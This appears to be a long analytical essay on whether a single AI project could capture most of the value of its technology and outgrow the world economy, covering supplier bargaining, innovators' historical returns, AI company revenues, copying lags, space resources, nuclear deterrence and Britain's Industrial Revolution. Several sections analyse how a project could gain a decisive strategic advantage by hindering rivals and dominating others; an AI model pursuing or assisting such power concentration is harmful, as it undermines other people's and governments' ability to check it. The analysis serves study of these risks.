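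Both models also need adjusting to fit the project. Jackson and Kanik's monopolist has to hire engineers from the rest of the economy, and it makes some of its profit by holding down their wages. A project whose AI did its own research would need very few engineers. Its profits could compensate workers only if a government could tax the project, which would be difficult for a country that only imported the AI.

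### Bargaining with a supplier that is hard to replace

A seller with many small customers can set a price and refuse to negotiate. The project can't do this with ASML, because each side has something the other can't easily get elsewhere.

Suppose a joint venture between ASML and the project would be worth 100. If they don't agree, ASML can wait and deal with the project's closest rival, an option worth 40 to ASML. The project can use older chips while it tries to build its own machines, an option worth 30 to the project. Without an agreement they would have 70 in total, so agreeing adds 30. If they split that 30 equally, ASML ends up with 55 and the project with 45.

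If ASML has no rival buyer to wait for, its fallback might be only 5. An agreement then adds 65, and splitting that equally leaves ASML with 37.5 and the project with 62.5. ASML's machines are just as useful as before, but its share has fallen by about a third because it has nobody else to sell to on similar terms.

With an equal split, each side gets 50 plus half the difference between its own fallback and the other's. The project therefore gains as much from lowering ASML's fallback as from raising its own by the same amount.

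| Situation | ASML's fallback | Project's fallback | ASML gets | Project gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival is close behind | 40 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| A rival is close behind and any delay would cost the project its lead | 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| No rival for years | 5 | 30 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| No rival, and the project can almost make the machines itself | 5 | 85 | 10 | 90 |

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about ASML largely because they disagree about which row applies. Davidson favours the rows with a close rival, but he accepts that ASML's position would be much weaker if the project could stop anyone else from developing similar AI for years. Eliminating rivals would therefore let the project both charge its customers more and pay its suppliers less.

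The equal split is only a convention, and the side that loses less from a delay usually gets more. A month of talks would cost ASML a month of extra profit, but a project with a six-month lead would lose a sixth of that lead. The project's better AI might help it estimate the lowest price ASML would accept or hide the highest price it would pay, though neither would help much if ASML could see that the project was in a hurry.

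The project's share would also fall if it needed several such suppliers. Suppose four suppliers are each essential and each has a fallback of 5, while the project's is still 30. Agreeing adds 50 to their combined fallbacks, and an equal split of that gain gives each of the five parties 10. Each supplier then gets 15 and the project gets 40, compared with 62.5 when ASML was the only essential supplier. The chip industry has other companies that would be hard to replace, so this case may be closer to reality.

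Buying ASML wouldn't necessarily save the project money. Shareholders who understood their position would want at least as much for the company as it could get by bargaining with the project. The project would save money only if shareholders undervalued ASML, which is possible if most investors don't yet believe in the project's technology.

Customers could bargain too, if they bought as a group. In the first example, suppose a single agency buys AI for everyone, and neither it nor the project has any other option. If they split the €3,200 equally, each side gets €1,600. The project earns what it would at a single monopoly price, but customers gain twice as much because all 80 units are sold. A project that could charge each customer a different price would earn less this way and would probably try to deal with customers separately.

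### What innovators have kept in the past

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators in private business, excluding farming, received about 2.2% of the value of new technology between 1948 and 2001, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his paper by the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

Nordhaus looked for profits above the normal return on investment and risk. Rapid productivity growth would lead to high profits if innovators kept most of the value they created, and to lower prices if they kept little. He estimated that innovators captured 7% of the gain in the first year, and that their extra profits then shrank by 20% a year as patents expired and competitors copied or improved on their work.

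Suppose an invention is worth €100 a year to society for ever. The inventor makes €7 in the first year, and profits fall by 20% each year after that. If we discount future amounts at 9% a year, a rate that reproduces Nordhaus's result, the invention is worth about €1,110 today and the inventor's profits about €24, or 2.2% of that.

The estimate looks very low for such an inventive economy, but it is consistent with company returns. American companies outside finance earned only 5.9% a year after tax on their capital over four decades, close to what the capital cost them. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the work to individual industries and again concluded that consumers got nearly all of the benefit.

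The share of an invention's value that its maker keeps varies widely around the average. Anyone can use a better method of weather forecasting, so its inventor may earn nothing from it, but a drug company with a strong patent may keep a large share of a new drug's value.

A sole project with secret technology could capture a larger share of the gain at first than Nordhaus estimated, and its profits could shrink more slowly. If it captured 90% of the gain in the first year and its profits still shrank by 20% a year, it would keep 28% of the total value. If they shrank by only 5% a year, it would keep 58%. The project's share would therefore depend heavily on how long it could keep its technology to itself, even if it could charge high prices at first.

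Investors have overestimated this kind of profit before. Nordhaus calculated that if computer and internet companies could have kept 90% of the value they created in the late 1990s, their total worth should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise on the stock market. If they had kept only the share that innovators historically kept, the rise should have been about $400 billion. Those companies had many imitators, but the project, by assumption, would not, at least for a while.

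### What AI companies keep now

People who use AI seem to get far more value from it than they pay for. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026 and offered each a random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month. The answers imply that users would want an average of $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year nationwide. Consumers worldwide paid AI companies an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025.

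On those figures, the companies receive at most 8% of the combined total. Their true share of the surplus is smaller, since the revenue is worldwide and they have costs. For 2024, two of the same researchers compared $97 billion of benefits with $7 billion of American revenue, a similar ratio, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Nguyen's update in *What is generative AI worth?* puts the benefits at $183 billion by July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March. The benefit estimates come from survey answers, and people might behave differently with real money.

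The survey's question about losing every AI tool at once gives a rough idea of what a sole seller might do. Half of users would have given up the tools for about $11 a month, but 12% refused even $500. A sole seller charging everyone $11 would earn less than $6 a month per current user. If it charged $500 and kept only the 12%, it would earn $60 a month per current user, or about $83 billion a year in total. It would therefore have good reason to drop most of its customers, unless it could charge them different prices. The real amounts would be lower, since people usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it.

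Some AI companies get much more revenue from businesses than from consumers. Anthropic took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, when it made its first operating profit (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*). Revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, but the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports that most of the revenue came from usage fees, based on how much text and other data the models processed.

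Much of the money goes to the companies that supply computing power. Sacra, a research firm, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion in the third quarter. Revenue was 1.72 times that spending, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter, and Anthropic blamed the fall mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power. OpenAI's operations lost $20.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion. About 81% of its direct cost of providing services went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

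AI companies can lose money overall even if they charge customers more than it costs to serve them, because they also spend heavily on research and on training new models. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) notes that Anthropic had a profit margin of about 10% in the first half of 2026 by its own adjusted accounting, which leaves out some costs. But a company that rents scarce computers is in a similar position to the project in its talks with ASML. A project with its own chip factories and data centres would keep more of its revenue.

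*The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026) argues that even the first company to build AGI won't make the enormous profits that investors expect, because competition and cheap models will pass the gains to the businesses that use AI and then to their customers. Graylin also co-wrote a study of 51 business projects, in which those that let AI act on its own and refer only difficult cases to people had a median productivity gain of 71%. That figure shows how much users can gain, but not how much they would pay if only one company sold the AI.

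Graylin's argument is strongest for routine work, which outsiders' existing AI can do, and weaker for work that only the project's AI could do well, such as designing a better robot.

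## Whether copying would stop the project outgrowing everyone else

High prices would make the project rich, but it could gain far more by growing fast. If its industry kept growing faster than everyone else's, it would eventually make most of the world's goods, whatever it charged for them. Copying is the main thing that might stop this, because it lets others use an invention without discovering it themselves. The claims about growth below rest on arithmetic, while those about copying rest on history, recent measurements of AI models and a good deal of guesswork.

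### How a head start widens

Countries have lately doubled their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that starts eight times larger than the other stays eight times larger.

In Forethought's essay, Davidson argues that this would change once machines could do all the work. Extra output could then buy extra labour, in the form of robots and computers. The extra labour would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He illustrates this with an equation:

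*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the economy's starting output, *Y*(*t*) is its output after *t* years, and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment, the growth rate is *k* times current output. If *k* is 0.01, an economy of size 2 grows at 2% a year and an economy of size 1 grows at 1%, so the ratio of their sizes rises, slowly at first.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
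|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

In year 50 the equation divides by zero and the larger economy becomes infinite. A real economy would run into physical limits long before that, so the equation illustrates a tendency and isn't a forecast.

The smaller economy reaches size 2 in year 50, so it follows the same path as the larger one, always 50 years behind. The gap in size still widens, because the larger economy grows by more in each successive 50 years.

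Davidson also gives a more realistic example. At today's growth rate of about 3% a year, an economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large as its rival. The argument needs growth that fast, because at 3.5% a year, which economists forecast for 2050 even with highly capable AI, a 14-year lead would make the leader only 62% larger.

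### Why the leader needs more than half

The table leaves out trade. Suppose one economy of size 2 and three of size 1 have the same technology. If none of them trade, the largest economy's share rises from 40% to 94% by year 49. But if the three smaller ones trade freely with each other, they grow like a single economy of size 3 and outgrow the largest, whose share drops to 14% by year 30.

Davidson therefore concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output. It could then refuse to trade and still outgrow everyone else, so it could hold out for deals that kept it ahead. If a leader with less than half refused to trade, its share of world output would shrink towards zero.

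The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson doubts that it could bargain its way to a majority, because other countries would have the better fallback if talks failed and could insist on a deal that kept everyone's share the same. Trade hasn't given it a majority in the past century, but a large lead in AI might. If its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, a figure Davidson takes from Britain's industrial rise, its share would reach 73%. A bloc of the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia would already have slightly more than half.

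A bloc might split, though. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might prefer that nobody form a bloc. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could prevent this, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. A single company has an advantage over a bloc because it already has one management.

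The company would start at a disadvantage because it would produce far less than half of world output. The rule about half assumes that everyone has the same technology, and so the same *k* in the equation. A company with 1% of world output would need a *k* more than 99 times everyone else's just to grow faster than they did. It could also grow faster if the others had no advanced AI, and so no accelerating growth, but it would then have to pass half of world output before they acquired it.

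### One company against the world's capital

Davidson's company, introduced earlier, has $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. Doubling every month would be enough, but doubling more slowly would leave it far behind.

| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
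| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

With yearly doubling, close to the estimates for ordinary technology, the company would have less than half a per cent of the world's capital when its monopoly ended. It wouldn't need to double monthly from the start if its growth kept speeding up. If the doubling time halved with every three doublings, it could start at about 2.4 months and the company would still finish in nine months.

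Davidson at first assumed that a company would have lost if it was still smaller than its rivals when they caught up. Costs fall with experience, and the rest of the world, with far more factories, would learn more from its next doubling than the company had ever learned, so its machines would then be better as well as more numerous. He therefore looked at how fast the number of machines could double when AI first matches people.

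He later decided that he had been considering the wrong AI, because rivals would not have equally good AI until the company's own AI was improving more slowly. By then, the company would have much more capable AI than it started with, and would have had longer to experiment with robots. Smarter AI might also learn more from each robot it built. The company would go through many doublings, applying the lessons of each one to the next. The rest of the world could build as many machines in a single doubling, but would not have that chance to learn along the way.

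This made the company's victory seem more plausible to Davidson, though he would still bet against it. In the version he finds most plausible, the company has a lead of about six months and $250 billion of physical capital, and its robots take about a month to double in number, then double faster. If the doubling time stayed at a month, the company's capital would reach only $16 trillion in six months. To pass $400 trillion in that time, each doubling would have to take about an eighth less time than the one before.

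But the target may be too high, because much of the world's capital consists of homes, shops and offices, which do little to help build more machines. Davidson and Kokotajlo agree that capital should be weighted by its usefulness to an automated economy. If only a tenth of the $400 trillion counted, the company would need 5.3 doublings instead of 8.6. That would take just over five months at one doubling a month, or just over five years at one a year.

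### Inventing quickly and copying slowly

The company could outgrow everyone else only if its technology didn't spread to them first. Davidson expects sales and foreign production to spread it by default. Countries such as Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology others developed. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

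In a country with many competing firms, it would take a large government effort to stop them selling designs that foreign firms will copy. Suppose a robot maker can earn €1 billion by selling a design abroad, but foreign copies will later cost its country's industry €3 billion. If the robot maker bears only a tenth of that loss, it comes out €700 million ahead, while other firms in the country lose €2.7 billion. A project that owned the whole industry would bear the whole loss, so it would refuse to sell. Davidson accepts that this would make copying less of a problem for a single company.

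Kokotajlo thinks copying would hardly matter even if the project sold a great deal. Engineers copying a new product have to take it apart, work out how it was made and set up their own production, all at human speed. If the project's research is 100 times faster than theirs, the project will have replaced the product many times before they finish. The table assumes that people would need two years to copy a machine and that the project always has more to discover.

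| Speed of the project's research | Speed of copying | Time to make the copy | Project's progress meanwhile, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1× | 2 years | 20 years |
| 100× | 1× | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100× | 10× | 10 weeks | 20 years |
| 100× | 100× | 1 week | 2 years |

Davidson objected that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, because a copier starts with clues. Kokotajlo then realised they were picturing different situations. Davidson imagined similarly capable AI on both sides (the last row), while Kokotajlo imagined superhuman AI on one side and people on the other (the second row).

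The disagreement is therefore about what AI outsiders would have, and when. Davidson suggested that German firms could use Chinese AI a few months behind the leader's. Kokotajlo replied that six months would be an enormous gap during an intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, when the leading company's AI has sped up algorithmic progress 100-fold, a project six months behind still doesn't have AI that matches the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that such a gap might be like the leader having 1,000 times as many researchers, who think four times as fast and are much smarter. He conceded that Germany's copying could well be too slow.

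Davidson expects the intelligence explosion to run out eventually, after which outsiders would get AI about as good as the project's. If building up industry took many more years, outsiders would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the intelligence and industrial explosions to overlap, so that the project would already have more than half of the useful capital by then. Neither has much evidence about the timing, because the timing depends on how fast very advanced machines could multiply.

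Outsiders might also get good AI sooner by buying it. If several companies sold the best AI, some customers would use it to copy other companies' products. A sole project could instruct its AI not to help with copying, and would have good reason to, because the products being copied would be its own.

The project might also try to delay its rivals. Kokotajlo imagines the leading company persuading its government to pool the country's computing power in one national project led by that company. Without such a move, rivals with more computing power could catch up quickly. Kokotajlo tried to describe Israel outgrowing the rest of the world with a six-month lead and 5% of the world's computing power, but abandoned that scenario because the United States, with more than ten times as much computing power, would soon catch up.

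Spying would probably become harder once AI does the research, because no human employee would need to know the secrets and there would be nobody to bribe or replace with a spy. Davidson agrees but thinks spies and hackers spread far less technology than sales and publications do. Stolen plans also take time to use. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and still took four more years to make its own.

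Some products might be impossible to copy. A reader of Davidson's essay argued that people wouldn't be able to understand many machines designed by superintelligent AI, and that others would need manufacturing methods people couldn't reproduce. This seems likely for some products, but ordinary factories would have to make the project's first robots, and their staff would see every step.

Outsiders could also start an industrial explosion with obsolete copies, as long as those robots can help build more robots. Suppose outsiders have $4 trillion of copied robots that double every year, and the project has $1 trillion of better ones. If the project's robots double every six months, it overtakes the outsiders in two years. If they double every month, it does so in just over two months. Obsolete copies would therefore give outsiders a useful amount of time only if the project's machines weren't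 multiplying much faster than theirs.

### What it costs to keep secrets

A project that refuses to sell its technology also gives up income. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made this objection to an earlier argument of Kokotajlo's. Companies sell access to their inventions to fund the development of more. A company that kept everything to itself would have less to spend on computing power and would fall behind those that sold. Christiano thinks selling helps a company grow faster until it is already a large part of the world economy.

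Kokotajlo answered that AI projects can run for years on investors' money without making a profit. He later conceded that if AI were making the outside economy boom, investors who could afford the leading project one year might be too poor, relative to others, to afford it the next. That danger is smaller in the scenario here, where the outside economy grows much as it does today. The project could also sell what its AI produces while keeping the AI itself secret, as Google sells the use of its search engine without revealing how it works.

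Kokotajlo found a different mistake in his own argument. In 2019 he had claimed that if AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between about four months and three years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with one measured in calendar time.

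Suppose a company has 300 ideas that nobody else knows, and everyone else discovers 100 ideas a year. The company is three years ahead. If everyone else speeds up tenfold, they need less than four months to discover 300 ideas. To stay three years ahead, the company now needs 3,000 secret ideas.

Kokotajlo compares two companies that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between the cars grows, but the rear car stays three seconds behind, just as the smaller economy in Davidson's equation stays 50 years behind. If most new ideas are public, they act like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time between them shrinks.

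A project that makes nearly all the progress itself gains little from progress made by others, so this correction hardly affects it. The correction matters much more for a company that is merely the first of many, like today's AI laboratories. Kokotajlo guesses, without offering a calculation, that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead to dominate.

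### How quickly others reproduce AI now

Open-weight models give some of the best evidence on how fast AI capabilities spread, because anyone who downloads one can keep using it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares their hacking skills with those of closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for several other skills, and *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks.

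| Comparison | How far open-weight models lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability, October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Overall capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
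| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The gap is wider on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, so the shorter lags may partly reflect training for the tests. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from 6 to 10 months in 2025, but cautioned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps, such as Claude Mythos Preview's.

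The followers' models can also be far cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. For many buyers, the lower price would make up for using a model that is five months behind.

Some of this speed comes from distillation, in which customers train their own models on a leading model's answers. Anthropic complained in July that Chinese rivals were closing the gap this way without permission (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By November the practice had spread so widely that it could undercut American limits on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

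But leaders can slow copying down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Chinese company Z.AI missed a November release date for its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation were improving. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. As a result, Z.AI's model could slip into 2027. Its rival Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses that computing power entirely. Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

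These lags all come from developers who could study the leaders' products and publications. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), an essay about slowing AI development, separates what Chinese companies can do with their own computing power, talent and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and other channels. This distinction matters for the project because outsiders would have to rely on what they could do themselves if it stopped selling its best AI. Nobody has measured how long they would then take to catch up.

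If rivals continued to catch up as quickly as they do today, the project would probably lose its monopoly within a year, much too soon for a stock of machines that doubles yearly to outgrow everyone else's. But if the project's research ran 100 times faster, a lead of a few months would be equivalent to decades of research at today's pace.

There is some direct evidence that AI behind the frontier can work backwards from clues. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. This supports Davidson's view that AI can speed up copying as well as inventing. But Firefox's code is public, and a robot would be harder to copy because the copier would need a working factory as well as a working design.

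### Claiming resources in space

Even if outsiders eventually copied every useful technology, that wouldn't give them resources someone else already owned. This is why claiming the solar system's resources makes a temporary lead permanent in Davidson's thought experiment from the first section.

Whether a leader could claim a larger share of those resources than it had of world output depends on how much it gains from a head start. Suppose two countries build identical solar collectors that copy themselves, but the second starts six months after the first. If the collectors double every month, the first country will have 64 times as many as the second, or 98% of the total, when the two countries run out of room. If they double every year, it will have only 59%. The first country takes nearly everything only if its head start lasts for several doublings.

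Rivals would have time to respond. So little of the sun's energy reaches the Earth that an industry using that amount would have to double about 30 times to use the sun's entire output. That would take two and a half years if it doubled every month, or 30 years if it doubled every year. Before then, other countries could build their own collectors, cut off the leader's supplies or attack its launch sites. They could also demand a share of the resources in return for not interfering.

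Davidson thinks other countries might well resist the leader's expansion into space, because a country that controlled the solar system could later dominate them. The leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their territory. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is another obstacle, at least on paper, because it forbids countries to claim territory in space. Even if the project respected property, as assumed, it would have to decide what counted as property where nobody had owned anything before.

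### Wealth and nuclear weapons

Davidson presents outgrowing the world as a peaceful route to a decisive strategic advantage, the power to dominate everyone else. He reasons that a much larger economy brings better technology, and better technology wins wars. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Kokotajlo similarly says that if everything moved 100 times faster, a six-month lead would be like a 50-year lead in military technology. He thinks that over the past century even a small country with a 50-year lead could have beaten a large one.

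Historical examples only partly support this. Kokotajlo once suggested that Germany in 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910. A reader objected that German tanks would have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied them. The same reader noted that the United States invaded Afghanistan with weapons about 30 years ahead of its opponents' and still suffered a political defeat. The first example is more relevant to the project, whose advanced machines would also depend on less advanced suppliers until it was self-sufficient.

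Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raised a more basic objection in an exchange with Davidson. Before nuclear weapons, a country's ability to resist coercion depended heavily on the size of its economy. It no longer does for a country with a second-strike capability, meaning one that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country. Winter-Levy expects this to remain true however much AI enlarges the American economy, as long as nuclear deterrence holds.

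Davidson agreed that leaving this out of the essay was an oversight. The main reply is that such a large economic lead would also bring a large technological one, which might eventually let the leader find and destroy an opponent's weapons or stop them in flight. This is speculative, and the period before the leader could do it would be dangerous, because a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might threaten to use it first.

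Winter-Levy disputes that wealth would let the project coerce other countries, but this doesn't affect the argument about growth. North Korea's weapons protect its government, but they haven't given it a larger share of world output. Similarly, a nuclear-armed country could probably stop the project from seizing its mines and factories, and might be able to demand something in return for peace. Stopping the project from growing elsewhere would be harder, because few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over solar collectors in space.

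## What Britain's early lead in industry did for Britain and its trading partners

The closest historical parallel to the project's lead is Britain's Industrial Revolution, which is often compared with AI. In January 2026 the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asked whether AI could bring a second "Great Divergence", historians' name for the gap that opened between industrial countries and the rest. Between about 1760 and 1860, machines transformed British cotton spinning, iron-making and transport while most of the world still worked by hand. Britain got richer, but its foreign customers received much of the benefit because competing British firms kept cutting their prices. The evidence for this comes from business and trade records and from models fitted to them.

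### How cheaper cloth carried the gains abroad

Suppose a British workshop makes 100 yards of cloth a month and trades them for 100 sacks of foreign wheat. New machines then let the same workers make 1,000 yards. The new price of cloth determines how the two sides split the gain. The table assumes the workshop can sell all its cloth.

| Price of a yard | Wheat the workshop gets per month | Cloth a farmer gets per sack |
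|---|---|---|
| 1 sack | 1,000 sacks | 1 yard |
| 1/5 of a sack | 200 sacks | 5 yards |
| 1/10 of a sack | 100 sacks | 10 yards |

The workshop keeps the whole gain if the price stays the same, and the farmers get all of it if the price falls to a tenth. In the middle row, each yard buys only a fifth as much wheat as before, so Britain's terms of trade have fallen by 80%. The workshop still gets twice as much wheat as before because its output has risen tenfold.

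Real prices fell about as steeply. The most detailed series comes from the account books that Harley used in *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles during the Industrial Revolution*. It covers three grades of cotton yarn, and a higher grade number means a finer thread. Prices are in pence per pound, adjusted for the cost of living.

| Period | Grade 18 | Grade 40 | Grade 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1785–89 | 47 | 142 | 761 |
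| 1790–94 | 36 | 97 | 318 |
| 1800–04 | 27 | 55 | 80 |
| 1810–14 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| 1820–24 | 11 | 22 | 51 |

The price of the finest yarn fell by almost nine-tenths in fifteen years. Cloth prices fell more slowly because weaving was still done by hand, but a standard piece of calico that cost 49 shillings in the early 1780s cost less than 10 by the late 1820s. *Cotton Textiles And The Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Gupta) uses an export price index that fell by a factor of about 6.5 in real terms between the early 1770s and the early 1820s. Foreigners were buying 65% of Britain's cotton goods by 1860, according to *The British Industrial Revolution, 1760-1860* (Clark, 2004), so a large part of the saving went to them.

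The inventors did well at first. Richard Arkwright patented a spinning machine in 1769 and made large profits for more than a decade. Competitors copied the machine and challenged the patent, and prices dropped quickly once the patent lapsed in the early 1780s. Harley looked for unusually high profits in the accounts of three later firms and found none. A weaving business earned an average of about 11% a year on its capital between 1777 and 1809, when lenders to such firms got 5%. A spinning mill earned 10 to 13%, depending on how fast its machines wore out, and a third firm lost money on average. Three firms are a small sample, but all three survived a period in which many others failed, so the industry's average was probably lower.

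### Britain without its trading partners

*Made in America?* (Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor, 2008) estimates how much Britain itself depended on this trade, using a model of the world economy with three regions: Britain, North America (including the Caribbean) and everywhere else. Each region divides its land, workers and capital among up to eight industries, such as cotton textiles, coal and farming. Buyers treat British and foreign cloth as similar but not identical, so a region can import and export cloth at the same time. The solution is the set of prices at which every region sells all it makes.

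The researchers fitted the model to data for England in the 1760s and for Britain in the 1850s. They then cut the land, labour and capital of the other two regions to a twentieth of their real size, which left Britain almost nobody to trade with, and solved the model again.

| Effect of losing nearly all trade | 1760s | 1850s |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare (what an average household can buy) | −3% | −28% |
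| Real wages | −14% | −34% |
| Real profits | −19% | −37% |
| Real land rents | +45% | +40% |
| Cotton textile output | +26% | −59% |

In the 1760s England imported more cotton cloth than it exported, so losing trade would have helped its cotton industry. By the 1850s the industry depended on foreign customers.

Clark and colleagues conclude that without trade, British income per person would have risen by only 5% between the 1760s and the 1850s instead of 45%. The 5% appears to come from reducing actual income in the 1850s by the share that would have been lost without trade (1.45 × 0.724 = 1.05). This compares an England with trade in the 1760s to one without it in the 1850s. If England had lacked trade at both dates, it would have started slightly poorer, and income would have risen by about 9%.

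Britain depended much more on its trading partners as a whole than on any one region. In the 1850s, losing trade with North America would have reduced Britain's welfare by about 2%, and losing trade with the rest of the world would have reduced it by about 10%. Losing both would have reduced it by 28%. If Britain lost only one, the other could partly replace it. When the American Civil War cut off cotton supplies in the 1860s, India, Egypt and Brazil sent much more, although British mills still suffered.

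*The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution* (2014), by the same researchers, examines why Britain came to depend so much more on trade. Unlike their earlier work, it doesn't try to estimate how much of Britain's growth trade caused, because a model that takes technology as given can't show whether trade encouraged invention. It starts with the economy of the 1760s, which would have lost 3.3% of its welfare without trade, and adds the later changes one at a time.

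| Change made to the 1760s economy | Welfare lost without trade |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3% |
| Technology improves equally in every industry | about 3.3% |
| Technology improves as it really did, fastest in cotton | 9.4% |
| Population and capital grow as they really did | 18.3% |
| Both real changes together | about 33% |

Population growth mattered so much because farmland didn't grow with it. Britain had to import more food and pay for it with manufactured goods.

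The 28% figure is less certain than the contrast between the two dates. An earlier estimate by Harley put the loss from self-sufficiency in 1860 at about 6% of national income. Clark and colleagues tested their result by assuming that foreign goods were much easier to replace, one industry at a time. In most of these tests the loss stayed at 15% or more, but it dropped to 6.7% when they changed the assumption for a catch-all sector called "the rest of the economy". They dismissed that case because the sector sells mostly at home and the assumption was extreme. Yet in their 2008 data the sector supplies more than half of Britain's exports, though they added about two-fifths of that amount to make trade balance. The true loss could therefore be well below 28%, but it would probably still be several times the loss in the 1760s.

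### Who gained and who lost

Within Britain, trade helped workers and owners of capital but limited the rise in landowners' rents, because imported food competed with food grown on their land. Even so, when the 2014 model includes both better technology and a larger population, real rents more than double while wages rise by 45%.

The wage figure is disputed. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, follows the historian Robert Allen in saying that real wages stagnated during the early Industrial Revolution and kept up with productivity only after the mid-nineteenth century. That is hard to reconcile with a 45% rise by the 1850s. Even on the more optimistic account, many people worked their whole lives without seeing the gains.

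Hand-loom weavers gained at first but later lost out. Spinning machines made yarn cheap while weaving was still done by hand, so demand for weavers jumped. William Radcliffe, who came from a weaving family, recalled in his memoirs that a father earned 8 to 10 shillings a week at his loom in 1770. Between 1788 and 1803, whole families brought home 40 to 120 shillings a week. Then other workers moved into the trade and pushed pay down, and from the 1820s power looms began to replace the weavers. Many in Manchester ended up working 18 hours a day for collapsing wages. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) note in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even though cotton had become one of Britain's largest industries.

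In India, which had been the world's main producer of cotton cloth, millions of people spun and wove by hand. Broadberry and Gupta compare labour costs in Britain and India. In 1770 British textile workers earned about six times as much as Indian ones but produced only two or three times as much, so Indian cloth was cheaper to make. By 1820 they earned about five times as much and produced about 16 times as much, so the labour in British cloth cost about two-thirds less than the labour in Indian cloth. The 1820 productivity figure is rough, because Broadberry and Gupta assume that Indian methods hadn't changed and infer British progress from falling prices.

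Indian cloth producers lost their export markets first. Their sales to Britain fell sharply from the 1790s, and British cloth overtook Indian cloth in West Africa after the Napoleonic Wars. The cost of shipping cloth from Britain protected Indian producers in their home market for longer. One estimate puts Britain's share of that market at 10% in 1850 and 60% in the early 1880s, though the estimate depends on a guess about how much cotton Indians used.

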